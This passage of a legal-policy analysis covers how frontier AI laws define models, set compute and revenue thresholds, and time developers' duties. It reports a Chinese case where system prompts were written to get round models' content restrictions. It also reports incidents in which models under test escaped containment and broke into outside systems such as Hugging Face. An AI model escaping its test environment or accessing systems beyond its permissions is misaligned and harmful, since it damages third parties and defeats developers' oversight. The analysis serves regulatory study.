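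Under Sun and colleagues' test, the trained network that converts faces into lists of numbers is the model, and the database that stores those lists is part of the system. The lists look like weights, but they are the network's output, not parameters adjusted in training. Clearview's database threatened privacy more than its model did, because the network can't identify a stranger without it. A law that regulated only models would have missed most of the problem. However, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the cases had different outcomes mainly because privacy laws differed. Clearview is therefore better evidence that regulators can separate the model from the database than that confusing the two decided the cases.

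### The AlienChat prosecution

The distinction between a model and the system built around it was central to the defence of two developers jailed in China over AlienChat, a companion chatbot they launched in 2023 using language models from abroad. The service had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, when police detained the pair in April 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). The trial court in Shanghai relied on a random sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and found obscene material in 3,618 of the chats, or 29%.

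The defence argued that the two developers had not built the foreign models and that the models tended to produce obscene material anyway. The court focused on the system prompts the developers had written to get around the models' restrictions. One prompt told the model that users expected explicit sexual content. In September 2025 the court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to a year and a half for producing obscene material for profit.

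Since a system prompt is not part of the model, Sun and colleagues' definitions point to the same defendants. But they can't show how much the prompt changed the output. If the foreign model would have produced nearly as much obscene text without the prompt, the defence had a stronger case. An engineer could check by giving the model the same user messages with and without the prompt and comparing the answers.

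In January 2026 the appeal court adjourned, partly to consider whether to have experts explain the technology. It ruled on 3 December, according to the Beijing News report *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026). The court left the prison terms unchanged but changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" obscene material. Police, prosecutors and judges had disagreed about those two verbs since the investigation began. The trial court had chosen "producing" largely because it saw the prompts as the developers' own contribution to what the model wrote.

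法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a court in Yuyao, in eastern China, convicted six people over obscene chats and images. The court held that the defendants had substantial control over the output, even though users chose the characters and typed the requests. The judge said that a generative model is not itself a criminal tool, but that the defendants had "trained" it into one by rewriting system prompts and using other technical methods.

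The judge looked for whoever had control, which is a sensible way to assign blame. But rewriting a prompt isn't training in the technical sense, because the model's weights stay the same. The Shanghai trial court used "training" in the same loose way. This loose usage did little harm in these criminal cases. But in a law that treats anyone who trains a model as its developer, it could give the homework tutor's maker all of Larkmoor's duties for writing a page of instructions.

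### Model cards, system cards and Claude Fable 5

Companies use the words loosely too. A *model card* is a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. OpenAI published one for GPT-3 in 2020 but called the equivalent document for GPT-4 a *system card*. Anthropic made the same change in 2025 with Claude 3.7. Sun and colleagues link the change to products that had come to include filters and other parts besides the model. Google DeepMind kept the name "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, though the document also covers safety filters in the product.

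A law that required a "model card" without specifying what to test could produce documents about different things. One company might test its bare model and another its filtered product, which would probably look safer. A drafter can avoid this by requiring test results both for the model without its filters and for the product as customers get it.

Claude Fable 5 shows why both sets of results matter. Anthropic's June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls Fable 5 a model. Under Sun and colleagues' test, it was a system containing at least two models, because the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered any request that trained filters caught. The filters, which Anthropic describes as "separate AI systems", covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic told users whenever Opus 4.8 took over. The name Fable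 5 thus covered two models, and the newer one was also called Mythos 5.

A regulator who tested Fable 5's knowledge of dangerous biology through the public product would mostly have been reading Opus 4.8's answers. The results would have fairly reflected what an ordinary customer could get, but not what someone who stole Fable 5's weights could do. Benchmark scores can also combine the two models. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis listed its top score under Fable 5 "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8". That label is accurate, but a law that set a threshold by benchmark score would have to specify whether it meant the combined score or the score of Fable 5 alone.

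Later in June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same weights. If the order had named only Fable 5, those weights could have stayed in use as Mythos 5. An order should identify the weights if it is meant to cover a model, or the name a product is sold under if it is meant to cover that product.

### When one company controls both sides

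A large developer often trains the weights, writes the system prompt, chooses the filters and runs the service itself. In such cases it is fair to object that the line between model and system hardly matters, since a regulator can give every duty to the same company. Sun and colleagues accept much of this objection. They consider the line useful only where it matches a real division of control, and would revise or abandon it if it stopped doing so. They also think companies can divide the work by contract, as long as someone identifiable remains responsible for each duty.

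The objection holds for deciding which company is responsible, but a law also has to specify what that company must do. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI controlled both the models and the test environment. Even so, it was unclear whether the AI Act required a report, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

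The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents", but its definition covers only incidents involving systems. Legislators had written the Act for systems, added rules for models after ChatGPT came out, and never adapted the definition. The only category that plausibly fitted the break-in was serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property. OpenAI reported the incident anyway. The Commission's guidelines extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts. A drafter who adds models to a law about systems should therefore reread every definition that the new duties rely on.

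A drafter who wants a duty to cover filters and prompts can say so in the duty itself. Sun and colleagues recommend this over broadening the definition of "model", as California's SB 53 does by defining a model as a kind of system. In their view, a developer that sells a model bundled with other parts should keep its duties as the model's provider. They also support a proposal that each provider state in its documentation where its model ends. Larkmoor would then have to tell the maker of the homework tutor which filters are part of L-3, so that the maker knows which ones it still has to add.

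## Deciding which models count as frontier models

Even a sound definition of "model" covers everything from L-3 to a small spam-filtering network. A frontier law therefore also needs a coverage test, a clause that specifies the few models or developers that have duties under the law. Most such tests start from *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the usual American threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Laws differ in which operations count and what other conditions apply, so a model can qualify as a frontier model under one law but not another.

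### What the laws and bills say

California's SB 53 covers foundation models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations", in the words of Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). The model must also be trained on broad data, produce general output and be able to do a wide range of tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). L-3, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, is therefore a frontier model in California.

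SB 53's stricter duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an earlier version set the revenue threshold at $100 million and also covered some models below the compute threshold, but legislators changed both provisions. In November 2026 a state report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, as announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the legislature adopts such standards, the choice of threshold will matter less.

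New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a narrower main test and an extra one. Under the main test, a model counted if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The extra test covered *distillation*, which means training a new model to imitate the output of an existing one. A distilled model counted if the original was a frontier model and the copy cost more than $5 million. Amendments in March 2026 brought the Act close to California's law and its $500 million revenue threshold. Illinois has since become the third state with a frontier law, SB 315, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

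The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for models on general-purpose ones with "systemic risk", meaning those that have "high impact capabilities" or that the Commission designates as equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, though the developer can try to show otherwise. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a LawAI paper, notes that exceeding the EU's threshold is sufficient but not necessary for a model to be covered. California's law does not cover models below its threshold.

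In June 2026, US Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft framework, the Great American AI Act, to gather comments. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Representative Lori Trahan gives a $500 million revenue threshold for large developers but no compute figure. On 23 July, the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a much revised version of the draft's frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act. The bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan released an update in November that adds the risk of AI systems building their own successors.

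The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows California on compute but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. It measures both over the previous 36 months and includes affiliated companies.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Which models count | Which developers have stricter duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later training | Annual revenue over $500 million |
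| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Amended in March 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million in total computing costs for frontier models |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted | Close to California's test | Annual revenue over $500 million |
| EU AI Act | In force | High impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | No test of company size |
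| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | No figure in the official summary | Revenue over $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | In committee, update released in November | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later training | Large: revenue over $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

### Counting the operations

The six in the rule of thumb for pre-training is the number of operations per weight for each token. To make a prediction, the software multiplies by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For a model with 200 billion weights and 30 trillion tokens of training text, this gives

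6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

The model's training compute is well below the American threshold and more than three times the European one. Training it on 100 trillion tokens (10¹⁴) would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above both. It would cross the American threshold of 10²⁶ at about 83 trillion tokens.

For a model like K2-Horizon's largest, which uses only 23 billion of its 375 billion weights for each token, the choice of which weights to count can decide whether it crosses a compute threshold. If every weight is counted, the estimate for training on 30 trillion tokens is 6.8 × 10²⁵ operations, but the training would actually require about 4.1 × 10²⁴. The EU's threshold lies between the two figures, so an official who used the total number of weights from the company's website could wrongly place the model above it.

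Later training can also change the answer, as it does for L-3. If the developer of the first model, at 3.6 × 10²⁵, spends another 7 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.06 × 10²⁶ and the model counts as a frontier model in California. The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate than that for pre-training because the model has to generate attempts to be scored, and a second model may score them. SB 53 counts "reinforcement learning" but doesn't specify whether that includes generating and scoring the attempts or only updating the weights. The EU's AI Act is somewhat clearer, as its Recital 111 includes work meant to improve a model before deployment, such as generating synthetic training data.

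It can also be unclear whether the computing power used to train a parent model counts. Suppose a company downloads a model that another developer trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵. The resulting model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations to train, but the company performed less than a fifth of them. California defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so this company probably doesn't qualify. The FRONTIER Act has no such wording, and a court could read it as counting the whole 1.1 × 10²⁶. On that reading, the maker of the homework tutor could become a frontier developer by training a tiny adapter for L-3. SB 1047 had a separate test for this situation, which covered a company that fine-tuned a covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

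A distilled model, by contrast, can start from random weights. If Larkmoor trained a new model with 20 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of L-3's output, the rule of thumb would give 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, far below every threshold in the table. The operations used to train L-3 would probably not count toward the new model's total under SB 53, since the new model is not a modification of L-3. New York's original clause on distillation was meant to close this gap, though the $5 million minimum would have exempted the cheapest distilled models.

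The FRONTIER Act also has a drafting fault in how it counts compute. The count includes any "substantial modification" that a developer applies to an earlier model, but the bill defines that term as "a significant change in how such model is deployed", such as adding a feature or releasing weights, neither of which requires training. The definition also applies only to frontier models, although the clause that uses it is meant to determine whether a model is one. California's law uses "material modifications" in the same place, and the bill's drafters seem to have substituted their own term without checking how the bill defines it. They could fix this by writing "other additional training" instead.

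### Claude models under the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the American threshold of 10²⁶ training operations misses many of the models it was meant to cover. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. Many took "considerably less", and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

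Anthropic's figure shows that these models fall outside SB 53 only if it counts the same training as the statute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a clarification on social media that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, which the statute also counts. When a developer continues training an older model, the statute counts the original run too, and it is unclear from the clarification whether Anthropic's figure does. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to the post, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are both likely to be continuing to train older models. If Anthropic left out the original runs, some of its models could exceed the threshold.

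Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are probably not frontier models under California law. Anthropic very likely remains a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough, and Nesov notes that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable being above it. But SB 53 requires a published report for each new *frontier* model, so Anthropic could legally release a model below the threshold without one. It publishes system cards for its models anyway, but a company could stop doing so for models below the threshold.

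The EU's test is much less vulnerable to this problem. A model trained with "under 10²⁶" operations could have used 5 × 10²⁵, five times the EU's presumption threshold, and the Commission could designate a capable model even if its training took less than 10²⁵. A European regulator can therefore learn very little from Kaplan's statement about which Claude models are outside the rules.

Outsiders can learn little about a model's training compute on their own. Nesov guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which would have put them well above SB 53's threshold, but he has since lowered his estimate. A regulator who relied on such estimates would make the same mistake, because only someone with the developer's records can easily check whether a model crosses a compute threshold.

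### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which let developers get more from the same number of operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ a year after that.

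The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's, a difference that efficiency gains should offset in about 15 months at the estimated rate. By January 2027, a model trained with just over 10²⁵ operations should be roughly as capable as one trained with just over 10²⁶ when SB 53 became law. The estimate is an average across benchmarks, and the gains may be smaller for some dangerous skills than for others. But even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, it would offset the tenfold difference in about 25 months, which is not long compared with the time it takes to pass a statute.

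Whether this makes the threshold too high depends on what the law is for. If legislators worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as that level of ability becomes easier to reach. If they want to supervise only the few most advanced models, they may need to leave the threshold alone or even raise it, since otherwise more and more ordinary models will cross it. These laws seem to have both aims, since they refer to "frontier" models but also define catastrophic harm.

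The FRONTIER Act mixes the two. An official in the Commerce Department could raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them. When setting them, the official would have to try to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances are a reason to lower a threshold based on risk, which the Act wouldn't allow. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold in response to similar advances, and isn't limited to raising it.

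The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a frontier developer to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the same office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The power covers only frontier models, so the Secretary could not use it against a model below the 10²⁶ threshold, however good the evidence that the model was dangerous.

### Testing what a model can do

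Since compute is only a rough guide to ability, testing ability directly seems better. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, tried to do this. It covered models with at least tens of billions of weights that performed, or could easily be modified to perform, very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons. The order counted a model even if the developer had added safeguards, which avoids the problem of judging the weights by how the filtered product behaves.

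The same order also set interim compute thresholds, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote a more detailed test. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. SB 53 has no lower threshold for biological models. It also requires that a model be trained on broad data, so a model trained only on DNA would probably fall outside the law, however much compute was used. Someone designing a pathogen may want this kind of specialist model.

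A law that imposes duties during training can't rely on capability tests alone, because a developer has to build a model before testing it. By contrast, the developer can calculate the compute for a training run from its plans, before spending any money. Test results also depend on the tester's skill and the tools the model has, and a developer that would rather avoid regulation has little reason to look hard for a dangerous ability. Compute is harder to dispute, though a developer can still plan training so that it doesn't exceed a threshold. If Larkmoor had halved the compute for L-3's post-training, the total would have been exactly 10²⁶ operations, and SB 53 applies only above that.

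An early version of SB 1047 combined the two approaches. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and also any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test would have adjusted automatically as algorithms improved. At the rate of algorithmic progress estimated by Ho and colleagues, matching the 2024 model would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations by 2026, a 36th as many. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the cost of 10²⁶ operations in 2024 at more than $100 million, so a 36th of that would be about $3 million. The law would then cover many university groups and small companies, although its drafters meant it for the largest developers. Regulating these smaller groups might be justified if the 2024 model was dangerous, but nobody had shown that it was.

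Legislators later replaced this test with a minimum cost of $100 million. The important change was that a model now had to meet both the compute and cost conditions, whereas before it had needed to pass only one of two tests. The cost condition made no difference at first, since any model over the compute line cost that much anyway. As chips became cheaper, it would have exempted more and more models.

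Kaplan discusses another measure, *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a base model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories use it to set limits on their own progress. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss covers gains from better algorithms, because they lower the loss. But pretraining loss doesn't measure what models learn through reinforcement learning, which includes much of their ability to write code and solve scientific problems. Two companies' loss figures are also hard to compare unless both use the same test text. At present, pretraining loss is more useful as one of several things a developer reports than as a legal threshold.

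### Revenue and spending

Compute usually determines whether a developer has any duties, and tests based on money then determine how heavy they are. Revenue is easy to audit, and a revenue test spares small companies, but it can miss a laboratory with rich investors and nothing to sell. If L-3 was Larkmoor's first model, the company might have had no revenue when its engineers started using it in May.

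Spending on research and development deals with this better, and Ball and Ramakrishnan based their proposed company rule on it. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill ties coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments". But a large developer must have both spent at least $1 billion and earned more than $50 million. A company that spent $10 billion on a model and earned $20 million would be in the lowest tier. It would have to report serious incidents, but it would have to publish a report on the model only when it made the model available to others. While it kept the model in-house, it would not need a safety framework or an annual audit.

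Dollar thresholds also become outdated, but in the opposite direction from compute thresholds. According to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In 2023 it was already one of the leading developers, but it might not have reached the bill's $1 billion threshold. In 2026 it could pass the $10 billion threshold for the highest tier within months. Some of that money pays for running models for customers, which the bill doesn't appear to count as development, so the company's accountants would have to divide the cost of computers used for both purposes and would have some freedom in how they did it.

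### Designation and combined tests

The European Commission can also designate a model individually, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the number of weights, the size and quality of the data, benchmark results and the number of users, among other things. This is the best available way to cover distilled models and efficient models that stay under 10²⁵ operations. Designation makes the law less predictable, since developers can't know beforehand whether the Commission will choose their models. It also requires officials who can judge the evidence and defend their decisions in court, and companies will lobby them.

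Anthropic has proposed its own combined test, which would cover models over 10²⁵ operations whose developers earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*. The company has an interest in how lawmakers regulate it, but its proposal would cover any of its own models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, which SB 53 leaves out. Because developers can meet either the revenue or the spending threshold, the test would also cover a rich laboratory with no customers. It would still miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model cheaply.

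A drafter could start from Anthropic's numbers and add a power to designate exceptions, limited to models for which there is specific evidence of a dangerous capability. Compute would be enough to settle most cases early and with little effort, the financial test would keep the heavier duties off small firms, and officials would need to judge only the remaining cases individually. The statute should list what goes into the compute count, including reinforcement learning, synthetic data and the training of any parent model, and specify whose operations count when two companies have worked on the same weights. Whoever has the power to revise the threshold should be able to lower it as well as raise it.

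## Deciding when duties begin: training, internal use, release or update

If L-3 meets a law's coverage thresholds, the law's trigger determines when Larkmoor's duties begin. One verb in the bill may determine whether a safety report is due in January 2027, when the model's weights are still random numbers, or in November, when the public has been using Lark Chat for more than four months.

### One report on five possible dates

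Suppose a law requires Larkmoor to file a safety report before a certain event. The table shows when the report would be due under five triggers. For the test-based trigger, assume the law names a test of hacking skill and Larkmoor runs it on a few checkpoints. The March checkpoint scores below the level the law treats as dangerous, and one from 20 April is the first to reach it.

| Date (2027) | Start of training | Checkpoint reaches test level | Internal use | Public release | Update |
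|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January: training starts | Due | – | – | – | – |
| 20 April: checkpoint reaches the level | – | Due | – | – | – |
| 3 May: engineers start using L-3 | – | – | Due | – | – |
| 22 June: Lark Chat | – | – | – | Due | – |
| 20 July: new system prompt | – | – | – | – | Due if prompts count |
| 14 September: Lark Desk | – | – | – | Due if a new product on old weights counts | – |
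| 9 November: new weights in Lark Chat | Due if further training counts as a new start | Due if the law requires a new test | Due if staff use the new weights first | Due if new weights make a new model | Due |

A checkpoint is a saved file, while a release is a decision to let outsiders use something. During pre-training, Larkmoor saves a checkpoint about every six hours. It tests a few of them, gives its engineers one in May, and puts only the June and November checkpoints into products. If a law required a report for every "model" and a court read that as every checkpoint, Larkmoor would have to file about four reports a day, nearly all on files that nobody will use. A law that required a report for every named release would not cover the November weights, because Lark Chat kept its name when it began using them.

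Duties that begin at the start of training give a regulator the most time but nothing to test. Larkmoor could report how much compute it plans to use, how it protects the weights from theft and how it will contain the model during tests. SB 1047 would have worked partly this way, requiring developers to set up governance programmes before they began training, according to the California State Assembly. But developers would have to complete paperwork for runs that fail or that they abandon, and far more of it if the law also covered the small experimental runs that precede a large one.

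Using a test to trigger the duty ties it to what the model can do, but Larkmoor decides how often and how thoroughly to test. Between 26 March and 20 April, nobody at the company knows whether L-3 has reached the dangerous level. A developer that doesn't want to file a report can test late. The law could require tests after fixed amounts of training, though someone would have to choose the amounts and keep the test up to date.

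Duties that begin at internal use cover the weeks or months when only the developer's staff have the model. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Staff may also work with fewer safeguards than customers get. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

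Deciding what counts as use is difficult because the people who test a model are using it too. According to Brinton's November 2026 LessWrong post, *If it's not safe for the public*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dated Anthropic's internal models by when most employees could use them. A company can easily record that date, but duties that began then would come too late if 20 researchers had already spent a month using the model to build its successor.

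Public release is the easiest trigger to enforce, because anyone can see when it happens. It also comes last, so a company can delay its duties by keeping a model to itself. Brinton proposes removing that advantage by allowing companies to use only publicly released models for their own AI research. But his rule would put pressure on companies to release models that may be safe with 50 vetted engineers but unsafe with millions of strangers. Requiring a risk assessment before internal use would reduce the advantage of secrecy without encouraging early release.

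Rules for updates risk producing too many reports or too few. If every change must be reported, Larkmoor has to file a report for rewriting two pages of instructions. Limiting the duty to important changes means somebody has to decide which ones are important, and usually only the developer has the information to do that.

### When SB 53's duties begin

In California, the main trigger for duties is deployment. Under *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Larkmoor could therefore publish its report just as Lark Chat opens to subscribers. The public would get the information, but nobody outside the company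 could act on it before the launch.

Giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. This exception is sensible because, without it, Larkmoor would have to publish a report as soon as it sent L-3 to an outside laboratory for testing. That would give it a reason to delay outside tests until launch day.

Lark Desk would probably not require a new report, because it runs on the June weights. An agent that can send email creates risks that a chatbot doesn't, but the reporting duty depends on whether the model has changed. Whether the November update requires a report depends on whether L-3 has been "substantially modified". The statute doesn't define that term, but it requires a large developer to explain in its own safety framework how it decides. Larkmoor could write that 1% more training is not substantial. A developer that expected an update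 to be subtle, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of GPT-4o, could in good faith file no new report.

SB 53 handles internal use separately. A large developer's framework must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding to use a model "extensively internally", a phrase the law also leaves undefined. The developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. If Larkmoor files at the end of each quarter, officials will first read about its engineers' use of L-3 on 30 June, eight days after the public gets Lark Chat. The public will not see the summary, which is exempt from the state's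 public records law.

The threshold creates another timing problem. SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer once it has started training a frontier model and intends to use enough compute, so Larkmoor qualifies in January. But a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the May checkpoint has had only 9.8 × 10²⁵. On a literal reading, L-3 is not yet a frontier model when the engineers start using it, though it becomes one about five days later if training continues at a steady pace. A court might well reject this reading, since the definition of a developer assumes that a model still in training can be a frontier model. A drafter can avoid the ambiguity by writing "has been or is being trained, or that the developer intends to train".

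### The 30 days in the June 2026 order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 is the nearest thing to a federal review before release. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) described it as letting the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before their public release. The official text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release a model to "other trusted partners". These partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, and the public may get it much later or not at all.

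The order covers only models that the director of the National Security Agency designates based on a classified test of their hacking skills. It also rules out reading the section as authority for a compulsory licence or clearance. An earlier draft from May allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

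Even the full 30 days would leave a period of internal use before the review. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview about six weeks before its partners did. If the order had been in force and Anthropic had taken part, the government could have gained access nearly two weeks after the staff did.

Larkmoor has no trusted partners, so the order gives it no date to count back from. If the period were counted back from Lark Chat's launch instead, the government could have access from 23 May. But post-training doesn't end until 4 June, so officials would spend the first 12 days examining weights that the company was still changing. To give them 30 days with the finished model, Larkmoor would have to delay its launch until 4 July. A drafter who wants a review before release should therefore start the period when the developer hands over the weights it intends to release, and specify what happens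 if the developer changes them afterwards.

### The European Commission's long life cycle

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take the broadest view of a model's life cycle, which begins at the start of the large pre-training run and excludes earlier small experiments. Any later development by the same provider counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after the model reaches the market. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout the life cycle, with more thorough checks before important decisions.

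The duty to notify the Commission can begin even earlier. The provider should estimate the training compute before the large run starts, and must give notice within two weeks of knowing that the total will exceed 10²⁵ operations. At a steady pace, L-3 passes that figure on about 19 January, but the deadline depends on when Larkmoor knows that it will. If the company made its estimate on 11 January, it would have to notify the Commission by 25 January.

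In November, Larkmoor would update its documentation and continue its risk assessment without having to decide whether it had made a new model. This avoids the argument in California over what counts as "substantially modified", but a developer could keep training the same model for years, and no single update would require the complete set of documents that a new model does. How well the model was supervised would depend on whether the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, noticed which updates mattered.

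Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For L-3, that threshold is about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and the homework tutor's maker would use far less to train its small adapter. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the final text made explicit that this test never applies to the original provider.

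The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed number because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. If the modifying company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Larkmoor could make its customers' threshold about 11 times lower by keeping its compute secret, which seems odd.

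A third of the original compute is also a great deal of training. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that institutions have materially changed a model's abilities with far less. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test at present. As with coverage thresholds, compute is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of the effect of a small, well-chosen set of examples that teaches a model to ignore its safeguards. A drafter could add a second test that applies when someone removes safeguards or gives the model a dangerous ability, however much compute they use.

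Internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. According to Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, a law firm's guide, this covers a financial company whose staff rely on its own model to advise clients, even if the clients don't use the model themselves. It doesn't cover a company whose model only helps employees draft internal reports. Larkmoor's engineers use L-3 to write the company's software, which falls somewhere between these examples. Whether that use is "essential" to Lark Chat may depend on how much of the code L-3 writes.

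### Models under test that reached outside systems

These clauses became much more important in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face announced the July break-in days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI found in its technical report that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

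Other companies had similar failures. A model from Anthropic gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Soares adds that the Commission has acknowledged an earlier case from May, in which OpenAI's models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. OpenAI did not file the report that the AI Act required.

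A trigger based on release would have imposed no duties before an internal-only model caused harm. SB 53 does require developers to report critical safety incidents whether or not the model has been released, and the reporting form includes a question about internal use. But most categories of incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A break-in that hurt nobody would probably qualify only if the model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that clearly raised catastrophic risk. A wider definition would have covered warnings like the summer's events.

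In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argues that safeguards must cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as public releases. In a separate brief, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), he urges the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation.

MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, argue that rules for commercial products would not have prevented the harm, because it came from badly designed tests before any third party had access to the models. They think OpenAI should have used the better containment that was available. But no test environment is perfect, and nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably do what its developer intends, so the safest course would be to postpone dangerous experiments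 until the controls improve. A company that waits alone, however, risks falling behind competitors that don't. MacCarthy and Beier conclude that policymakers should oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research, which would bind all the competitors at once.

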